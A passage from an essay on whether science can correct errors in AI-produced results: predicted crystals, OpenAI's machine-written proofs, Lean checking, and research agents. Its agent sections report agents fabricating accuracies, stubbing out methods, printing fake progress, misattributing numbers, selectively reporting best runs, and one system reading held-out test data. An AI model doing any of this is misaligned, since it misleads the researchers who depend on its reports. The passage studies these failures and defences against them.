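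Nobody knows how much a single false paper affects a model's answers, and one paper among millions may have no effect. The danger is greater on narrow questions, where it may be the only paper. A specialist who finds it might know that her colleagues have never taken it seriously, but people seldom write that down, so a search tool can't retrieve it. Lewandowsky and Oberauer want a note on findings that nobody has tried to replicate. Such a note would be more useful here than in a printed journal, because software could read it too.

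## Results produced faster than they can be used: predicted crystals and machine-written proofs

A scientist who writes faster with a language model adds a few more unread papers a year, but AI systems that do the research themselves can add far more at once. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals, and in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day. Chemists and mathematicians can use at most a small share of these results soon, so most of the errors in them will remain uncorrected unless someone looks for them.

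### 380,000 predicted crystals

Google DeepMind built an AI system called GNoME to predict new inorganic crystals, a class of materials that includes battery electrodes and many superconductors. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) explain how it works in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. The system generates candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates the energy of each. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising candidates, and the network learns from the results before the next round.

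A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds. Researchers knew of about 48,000 stable crystals before GNoME, which found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known compounds. Many of these would break down into others in the set, and about 380,000 remained stable after the team compared them all.

A crystal that is stable in this sense may still be impossible to make. The calculation applies at absolute zero and doesn't provide a way to make the crystal, and some other compound may form faster. The team reported that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence for those 736, but they are only 0.2% of the 380,000, and the count leaves out structures that chemists tried to make and couldn't. These chemists also worked without GNoME's predictions, so the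 count doesn't show how often people used them.

### What the robot laboratory made

A second paper in *Nature* offered a way to make such compounds quickly. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays, while software chooses the recipes. The team picked 58 target compounds using stability calculations from a public database and Google DeepMind, and reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of them in 17 days. Even at that rate, making 380,000 crystals would take more than 400 years.

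The A-Lab identified its products by scattering X-rays off them, which produces a pattern that depends on how a crystal's atoms are arranged. Software compared each measured pattern with the one expected for the target. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data for all the claimed products, which they counted as 43. They found that the automatic analysis was unreliable and that the predictions had ignored disorder. A predicted crystal might have two metals in separate, regular positions, but in a real sample the two often share the same positions at random. The disordered version may be a compound chemists have known for decades. Leeman and colleagues thought this was likely for two-thirds of the claimed successes, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

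The A-Lab team conceded that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better than its software did, but defended the laboratory's achievement. The critics were experienced solid-state chemists, and one of them, Robert Palgrave of University College London, had raised doubts in public within days of publication. Their doubts came from deliberately checking the claims, not from a failed attempt to build a battery with an A-Lab compound. The A-Lab had itself used the predictions, but its mistakes in doing so looked like successes. When it failed to make a target, the team mostly blamed practical obstacles such as slow reactions, so a wrong prediction could easily have escaped suspicion.

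The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) gave GNoME's list the same kind of scrutiny in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. Google DeepMind stood by its paper. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the calculation for a promethium compound can be correct even if nobody wants the compound. But nobody will try to make an unwanted compound, so a mistake in its calculation will never cause any trouble.

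### 722 manuscripts in a day

Errors should be easier to establish in mathematics than in materials synthesis, because a bad proof can't be blamed on slow chemical reactions. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, largely the work of an unreleased model. The company had started training the model on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and by 21 September it was claiming more than 100 solved problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 15 years of full-time work.

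The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated both an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had borrowed from it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

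Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), drawing on Scientific American, credits experts. In both accounts, someone found it by checking. The two manuscripts had already used the faulty construction without any visible problem, because a proof that rests on a false step looks much like any other proof.

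Deliberate checking has turned up mistakes in other OpenAI proofs too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI program that checks proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. OpenAI's internal reviewers had missed these mistakes and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most of the 722 proofs will probably turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

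Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. This would help readers judge the successes. Suppose the model failed on 3,000 problems, and on 1% of them it wrote a wrong proof that looked right. Even that low rate would put 30 false solutions among the 372, or about 8%.

Some of the manuscripts are hard to use. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. People can also use a manuscript without testing it. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the 372 problem families for new lemmas and constructions that mathematicians might apply elsewhere. He corrected some statements and hypotheses while extracting these ideas, but left their validity for later study.

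### What a Lean proof guarantees

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, Infobae reports. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The check is as reliable for long proofs as for short ones, and it would reject a sign error that broke an argument. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs.

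People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. The formal statement should be that for any number there is a larger p such that p *and* p + 2 are prime. If the code has "or" instead of "and", Lean will accept a short and correct proof, but it shows only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid knew. Readers also need to check that the code doesn't assume a difficult step as an axiom or leave a gap with a placeholder. These shortcuts are much easier to detect than a mistranslation, because Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on.

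A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a different kind of mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released the solution on 8 September, a month before the 722 manuscripts, and by 6 October the team had shown that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but anyone who reuses an argument from the paper is relying on something that Lean never checked.

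Even so, Lean greatly reduces what people have to read. For a smaller set of results that OpenAI had announced earlier in 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader checking the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. OpenAI had labelled that set "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, tried to extend the method beyond mathematics. They had two AI agents answer four simple scientific questions, such as how long a cup of coffee takes to cool, with Lean proofs. The proofs ran from 115 to 428 lines, of which a person had to read between 16 and 97. Those lines contained the assumptions, including how the cup loses heat, and Lean can't check whether they fit a real cup. For the same reason,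 Lean couldn't have shown that the A-Lab's powders were already known compounds.

### The arithmetic of output against use

The growth in output matters for self-correction because the number of people available to use the results may not grow with it. Suppose each use of a false result has a 2% chance of exposing it, as in the formula from the ammonia case. If a field has 1,000 false results and later work uses them 10,000 times in total, spread at random, each result gets 10 uses on average. The chance that a result escapes exposure is then e^(−0.02 × 10), or about 82%, so about 819 remain unexposed.

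If AI systems produce ten times as many false results and these share the same 10,000 uses, each gets one use on average, and its chance of escaping exposure rises to e^(−0.02), or 98%. About 9,800 remain unexposed. The number exposed rises only from 181 to 198, and it can't go much higher, because 10,000 uses, each with a 2% chance of exposing a false result, will produce only about 200 exposures however many false results there are.

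| Chance that one use exposes the error | Exposed, of 1,000 false results (10 uses each on average) | Exposed, of 10,000 false results (1 use each on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 181 (18%) | 198 (2%) |
| 50% | 993 (99%) | 3,935 (39%) |
| 90% | Over 999 (nearly 100%) | 5,934 (59%) |

The bottom row shows that extra output causes trouble even where errors are obvious, because about 3,700 of the 10,000 results are never used.

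These figures assume that the number of uses stays the same. If it also grew tenfold, the share of errors exposed would stay at 18%, but the number of unexposed errors would rise from 819 to 8,190. The figures also assume that the number of false results grows tenfold, which need not happen when total output does. A system that produced ten times as many results with a tenth of the error rate would produce the same number of false ones.

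### Whether checking can keep pace

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) gives a reason to expect checking to fall behind. Writing a plausible paper used to take months of skilled work, which kept out a good deal of careless research. AI has greatly reduced that work without much reducing the work of finding out whether the paper is right. A field can keep up only while checking all its results takes no more time than its members have.

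Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this. Careless authors and paper mills can keep using unreliable systems as long as journals and employers reward papers that look plausible. Better generation lets one person produce many more papers, but each paper still needs its own check, and every reader who wants to be sure has to work through the argument again. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper. If OpenAI's manuscripts had included such maps, anyone who found the sign error could have seen at once which other manuscripts depended on it.

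Mo (2026) notes in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Mo estimates that if this continues while people's capacity to check results stays constant, the gap between output and checking could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. That estimate is too speculative to rely on. An agent that can do tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily produce twice as many results, and checking capacity is unlikely to stay constant when programs such as Lean and OSVerify already do some of the checking.

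Ma's argument is more convincing, but it applies much better to chemistry than to formal mathematics. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. If those figures are typical, a machine can check the logic of a proof in about a fifth of the time it takes to find one. OpenAI nevertheless released more than half of its main results in October without a Lean proof, so the time needed for formal checking can't be the only obstacle.

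The volume won't come from OpenAI alone. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Authors may have become more willing to disclose it, but 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

### Whether use will go where it matters

The natural reply is that people choose which results to use. Chemists will try to make the crystals that look most useful and mathematicians will study the proofs of famous problems, so they will find the errors in those, and errors in the rest won't matter.

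Suppose 100 of the 10,000 false results look important and attract half of all the uses, or 50 each on average. If each use has a 2% chance of exposing an error, each of these results has a 63% chance of exposure, compared with 2% if uses were spread evenly. The other 9,900 share the remaining 5,000 uses, which expose about 99 of them. The total number exposed falls from 198 to about 163, but it now includes 63 of the 100 important errors instead of two. The other 37 remain undetected despite being among the most heavily used false results.

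OpenAI's later announcements show how quickly an important result can attract attention. On 26 October the company said that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which computer scientists proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is roughly that the time any algorithm needs to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group examining the disproof includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi. They stressed that taking part did not mean they certified the result. Hardly any of the 722 manuscripts are likely to get such well-qualified readers.

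But the same case also shows why use may not expose errors. Hundreds of papers build on the hypothesis, typically by proving that if it is true, then some other problem has no fast algorithm. Such a theorem remains correct even if the hypothesis is false, so using the hypothesis this way could never have exposed it. If the disproof holds up, computer scientists relied heavily on a false assumption for 27 years. They at least knew that nobody had proved it, while readers of a false finding usually have less warning.

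The reply also assumes that people can recognize an important result before anyone has checked it. This is reasonable for a famous problem but much less so for a list of crystals. A chemist who searches GNoME's 380,000 structures for a battery material will pick the few with the best predicted properties. If a mistake made one of them look better than it is, she may discover this when she tries to make or test it. But she will never pick an excellent material that looks mediocre because of a mistake, so that error will stand, like a false negative result that discourages researchers from pursuing a good treatment.

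Another approach is to check important results before anyone can use them. OpenAI is doing this with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof keeps other researchers from building on any errors in it, but also from helping to find them. The day before the announcement, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI had consulted about its October release, advised companies not to choose in advance who sees their results first. It warned of unequal access and of companies trading on others' reputations. It recommended putting results in repositories that the companies don't control, with formal proofs and an account of how the companies chose the problems.

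## AI systems that build on results from AI systems

People can study only a few of the crystals and proofs that AI systems produce, but AI systems can also read papers and use results. An AI research agent carries out several steps of research, such as reading, running experiments and writing, with little human direction. If thousands of agents built on one another's findings, they would use many that no person has time to study. This would expose errors only if the failures were visible and the agents traced them to the original finding and reported them.

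### A preprint server for agents

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, set up a server where AI agents could upload papers and search for papers by other agents. Each "laboratory" was a group of language-model agents with roles such as PhD student, engineer and professor. The agents reviewed the literature, planned an experiment, wrote and ran the code, and wrote up the results. Their standing instruction was to find better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small model, to improve its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with known answers.

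For each new paper, the agents read five earlier papers from their own server and five from arXiv. Without any special technique, GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems. After 40 papers, which took about 51 hours and cost $92, the model solved 78.2% with the agents' best technique. When Schmidgall and Moor repeated the run without giving the agents access to their earlier papers, the best score levelled off at 73.8%.

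Using earlier work helped because the agents had a score that measured what worked. An agent that built on a useless technique would see no improvement, however persuasive the earlier paper was, and could try something else. Few fields offer such a quick test. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes software as an exception because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.

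Selecting techniques by their score kept the good ones but didn't expose bad papers. An agent that drops a technique has no need to find out why it failed or to tell anyone, so the paper stays on the server. The score also can't show whether a paper correctly explains why a successful technique works.

Luck can influence the score too. With 500 problems, the standard error is about two percentage points. If 40 techniques were equally good and their scores varied independently by that much, the best would beat the average by about four points. The effect was probably smaller here, because the techniques were all tested on the same problems. The winning technique, which combines several lines of reasoning according to the model's confidence, also raised GPT-4o mini's scores on three other tests, so its success wasn't just luck. But across five models it raised the average MATH-500 score only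 from 82.3% to 83.3%, and the average on a set of graduate-level science questions fell slightly.

### Invented results

Some of the agents' papers reported results that didn't match their experiments. Schmidgall and Moor don't say how many, but they call this arguably the most prevalent problem they faced. When code crashed, an automatic repair tool sometimes stopped the error by replacing the core of the method with a placeholder. Some programs printed realistic progress messages while generating the accuracy at random. When the code never ran properly, the agents usually reported this in the paper, but sometimes they made up plausible numbers.

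Schmidgall and Moor suspect that their selection process encouraged this. The system scored draft papers by the criteria of a leading conference and kept the highest-scoring one, so a draft that claimed higher accuracy was probably more likely to be kept. Journals that prefer positive results put similar pressure on human authors.

People checked the code and output behind every accuracy that Schmidgall and Moor reported. This makes the rise to 78.2% believable, but it means the best-known example of agents building on one another's work relied on deliberate human checking. Schmidgall and Moor don't describe the check as a condition for uploading a paper, so later agents may have read papers with false accuracies. An agent that tried to match an invented accuracy of 95% would have failed, but it couldn't have told from the paper alone whether the result or its own code was wrong.

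### False claims in a shared memory

Agents can also share a memory, a store of claims that they can all read and add to. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one of these claims is false. In the study, teams of six agents worked for six rounds on invented scenarios. Each agent received some sources, read the shared memory and proposed claims, and a rule determined which claims were admitted. Another agent then answered a question using only the memory. The study ran 100 set-ups with each of four models (three small open models and Claude Opus 5).

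When the memory contained one relevant false claim and no true one, the answering agent repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The agent had no other source and no reason to doubt the claim, so this result is less damning than it sounds. It declined to answer in all 1,551 cases where the memory was empty, so it wasn't just guessing. But an agent working on a narrow scientific question may often be in the same position, with one paper to rely on and nothing that contradicts it.

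A competing true claim helped considerably. In 160 such cases, agents gave only the false answer 15% of the time, though they often gave both answers. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the false answer in 16% of cases, and the weakest model did so in 60%. When there were three or more false claims and only one true one, agents gave only the false answer 42% of the time. All these cases came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. The results still suggest that a published contradiction can help protect AI agents from false claims if they find it.

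Li and colleagues also tested whether agents make matters worse by repeating what they read. They reran 60 set-ups with the agents unable to read the shared memory, under a rule that admitted every claim. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims per set-up fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but the total number of false claims admitted fell only from 28 to 27. Nearly all the false claims had come from the original sources. The repetition added agreement but no evidence, much as the reviews did in Greenberg's study of the muscle disease, which could mislead anyone who judges a claim by how many agents support it.

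Requiring support from two independent sources worked badly as a remedy. Such rules rejected most false claims but an even larger share of true ones, and copied claims often got through if someone had reworded them. Even a rule given complete information about who had copied whom admitted a false claim in 95% of cases when two separate sources supported it. Accepting only official sources worked better, with agents repeating falsehoods in 6% to 9% of answers, but that figure rose to 70% when Li and colleagues labelled a reworded falsehood as an official document.

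Someone who discovers a false claim in AI agents' memory must also remove it, along with any summaries and conclusions the agents derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memories and found much more research on storing and retrieving information than on withdrawing it.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

An agent's paper can also mislead when every number in it came from a real calculation. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied a public benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write papers on fifteen open research problems. A language model audited the 135 papers for integrity, and only 21 passed. The benchmark's creators attributed most failures to agents claiming work they had never done or reporting numbers that contradicted the records.

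Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people trace 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might train two versions of a program that reach 84% and 79% accuracy, and report 84% for the second. Another agent that builds on the second version will get 79%, attribute the gap to a detail it missed, and perhaps keep adjusting its own code until it reaches 84%. Many laboratories also blamed themselves when they couldn't reproduce Schön's results.

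An automatic check that only looks for a reported number anywhere in the agent's files would pass 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. The team wrote a stricter program that also compares the text around each number with the number's source. People agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it could certify only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were also traceable, so failing its test is not evidence that a number is wrong.

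Agents may also report their evidence selectively or ignore it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely mentioned this. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses finding that other research agents sometimes failed to revise their conclusions after contradictory results. If this is common, having more agents build on a false finding will do less to expose it than one would expect, because an agent may see its experiment fail and still report success.

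### Whether errors grow as agents pass them on

*Dead Science Walking* argues that AI systems will make the existing bias towards positive results much worse. Chauhan starts with the *null result gap*, the share of published claims presented as successful minus the share that are true. He puts these shares at 92% and 36% for psychology, a gap of 0.56. The 36% comes from a project that tried to replicate 100 studies, so he is counting every finding that failed to replicate as false.

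He then supposes that an AI research system favours positive evidence when it retrieves papers, when it summarizes them, and when another model evaluates the result. He multiplies a factor for each stage to get his *amplification index*, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, or about 2.18.

None of these factors comes from measuring an AI research system. Chauhan chose 1.4 for retrieval partly because an earlier study had found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. He recognizes that a 40-point difference is not the same as a factor of 1.4, and calls his number deliberately conservative. He loosely based the factor for summaries on how often language models overgeneralize, and the one for evaluation on their preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first. He shows that smaller factors still give an index above 1, but they must, because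 he defines every factor as at least 1. If retrieval favoured negative results enough to have a factor of 0.6, the index would be 0.94, and the system would slightly reduce the bias.

It's also unclear what the index multiplies. In one place Chauhan multiplies it by psychology's gap and gets 1.22, which he calls a saturated regime and not a probability. But a gap between two shares can't exceed 1. Even if a system presented every claim as successful and every claim it selected was false, psychology's gap would grow only to 1, a factor of 1.79. It makes more sense to apply the index to the odds that a claim is presented as successful. Those odds would rise from 11.5 to 1 to about 25 to 1, or from 92% to 96%, and if the share of true claims stayed the same, the gap would grow from 0.56 to 0.60. The increase is small because the literature is already so biased towards positive results.

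In what Chauhan calls *replication laundering*, one AI system makes a claim, another cites it as evidence, and the claim later reappears as a confirmation although nobody has run a new experiment. The idea doesn't depend on the index, and he admits that the evidence for it is indirect. In the shared-memory study, agents restated stored claims without new evidence, which shows the first part of the process on a small scale. The study doesn't show scientists or journals accepting the restatements as replications. In Nissen's model of how claims become facts, laundering would do more damage than an ordinary citation, because readers would count each restatement as a new positive result.

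The paper's strongest evidence that AI systems might spread errors is two studies it cites on retracted papers. In one, GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems, and it never mentioned a retraction or reliability concern. In the other, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells in their answers. Both studies are from 2025, so newer systems may do better, particularly if they look up a paper's status. But these systems mostly missed retractions, which seem to be the corrections human readers notice most.

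Chauhan suggests that developers disclose whether their systems can retrieve AI-generated reports as evidence. In his example disclosure, the system excludes its own reports until a person has audited them. This would prevent the system from using its own earlier report to confirm the same claim, but the audits would bring back the shortage of human time that machine users were supposed to relieve.

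### A hundred copies of the same model

Users expose more errors if they don't all miss the same ones. At the 2% chance per use from the ammonia case, a hundred independent users expose 87% of errors. But suppose all hundred run on the same model, which can't detect 60% of errors. If each user still has a 2% chance of exposing any other error, together they expose 87% of the remaining 40%, or 35% of all errors. Adding more users can't raise this above 40%.

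In the last row of the table, two models each account for half the uses. Each has a blind spot covering 60% of errors, but the blind spots are independent, so only 36% of errors fall in both.

| Users | Exposed after 100 uses | Exposed after 1,000 uses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no blind spot | 87% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| One model, blind to 60% of errors | 35% | 40% | 40% |
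| Two models, each blind to a different 60% | 44% | 64% | 64% |

In an example with invented figures, switching half of a thousand uses to a different model exposes far more errors than adding another thousand uses of the same model. However, different companies' models may share many blind spots because they learn from much the same text. Li and colleagues cite Guneet Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a paper on how AI judges make the same mistakes. By a standard formula, nine votes carry as much information as two independent ones if the correlation between any two judges' errors is about 0.44.

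In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor also ran three identical laboratories that could read one another's papers. The three laboratories wrote 120 papers, compared with 40 from a single laboratory, and their best technique scored 79.8% instead of 78.2%, a difference of eight problems out of 500. They reached good scores sooner but sometimes duplicated one another's experiments. The small gain is only weak evidence that identical laboratories add little, because returns might have diminished with varied ones too.

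Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that science corrects itself only if the people who check results are largely independent of those who produce them. When one AI system repeats the work of another that shares its architecture, he writes, the result is "not an independent test but an echo". He also warns that a false result may enter the training data of later models and influence which hypotheses they propose. He offers no measurements, and he is too generous to human science when he describes human errors as largely uncorrelated. Laboratories worldwide studied the same mislabelled HeLa cells, and fly immunologists used the same flawed eiger mutants. Still, human researchers have varied training and interests, whereas a company can run a million copies of one model.

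A shared blind spot does less harm when something outside the models checks the result. All the agents in *AgentRxiv* ran on the same model, but agreeing with each other couldn't raise their score, because the 500 answers were fixed. Lean similarly checks the logic of a proof, and a physical experiment can test a predicted material if the agents interpret the measurements correctly. When the only check is another language model, adding more agents is much less likely to help.

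### Agents that check on purpose

AI agents have a better record when their task is to find errors. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that they are proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. People must have used many of these papers for decades, and they either missed the faults or didn't publish them. The agents were looking for faults, so this is evidence that AI systems can find errors by checking papers, but not that they find errors while using the results.

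In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen and colleagues describe a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code, and a separate *audit agent* that can search these records. To test the audit agent, they inserted errors into claims and asked it to find them. Its F1 score was 96.5%, which means it found nearly all the errors and raised few false alarms. In a separate test, human reviewers who could question an audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of reviewers who had only the paper and the code.

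Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and the reviewers with an audit agent also had fuller records. But the audit agents caught a natural error too. The research system had accessed data reserved for its final test, which can make results appear better than they are. The team found the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier version, blocked the access and repeated the work. It could trace and fix the error only because the system had kept complete records. An auditor of older papers would usually have far fewer records, but AI systems doing new research can keep them with little effort.

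Another approach is to train agents to replicate papers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and AI for science. In each task, they hid one figure and gave the agent an hour and part of a graphics processor to repeat the experiment behind it, on a smaller scale if necessary. Their agent, Faraday, beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the AI-for-science tasks, which came from outside its training set.

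If agents can carry out a useful replication in an hour, David Hull's argument that checking everything first would make science extremely slow no longer applies to this kind of research. But the way Falck and colleagues score replications can give an agent a lower score for correctly reporting that a finding is false. An AI judge gives equal weight to five criteria: how closely the new figure matches the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment is faithful, whether the agent used its computing time well, and whether it acted honestly. An agent that faithfully repeats the experiment behind a false finding, sees no effect and says so could get full marks on the last three and nothing on the first two, for a score of 0.6. An agent that faithfully repeats the experiment behind a true finding could score 1.

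Training on such scores may teach an agent to keep adjusting an experiment until it gets the published result, which is closer to Peterson and Panofsky's integrative replication than to a real test. The marks for honesty and faithful method discourage this, and the judge can read the code, so drawing the expected figure without running the experiment would be a poor strategy. Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers, and most of their main results are probably sound, so an agent would rarely have been right to report that a result failed to reproduce. Adding papers with results known to be false, and rewarding the agent for failing to reproduce them, would show whether it can tell false results from sound ones.

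The judge was also not fully independent of the agent, because Faraday used GPT-5.5 to write its code and the judge was GPT-5.5. Both could miss the same bug. To guard against this, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings of the agents' work from 20 people who had PhDs or were studying for them. These experts also preferred Faraday in cases where the judge rated its work higher.

Agents can also test their own predictions. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes AITRAP, an online platform where agents explore problems by adding entries to a permanent public record. Some entries form "bridges" between problem areas. By 20 October 2026, five of the nine bridges had come from a single line of exploration, and one participant had registered a prediction that it would continue to supply the majority. The nine bridges were weak evidence for this, because five of nine is compatible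 with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 81%.

Other agents challenged the prediction three times because its terms were vague. The revised version defined what counted as belonging to the line of exploration, set a threshold of 50%, and required a verdict once there were at least 20 bridges. On 25 October, when the verdict was due, only nine of 79 bridges (11.4%) fitted the prediction. The prediction's author declared it false and gave up the reward. The program that counted the bridges had at first found none that fitted, but a test agreed in advance exposed a bug in it.

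This is one event, and Lei Zhenbing, the paper's first author, belongs to the project behind the platform. The paper attributes the faulty count to its authors, so people were closely involved. The challenges and the agreed deadline were enough to produce the refutation without anyone building on the prediction. The platform had no way to label a prediction as refuted. When the server rejected that status, the author posted the refutation as a separate entry and marked the original "not submitted".
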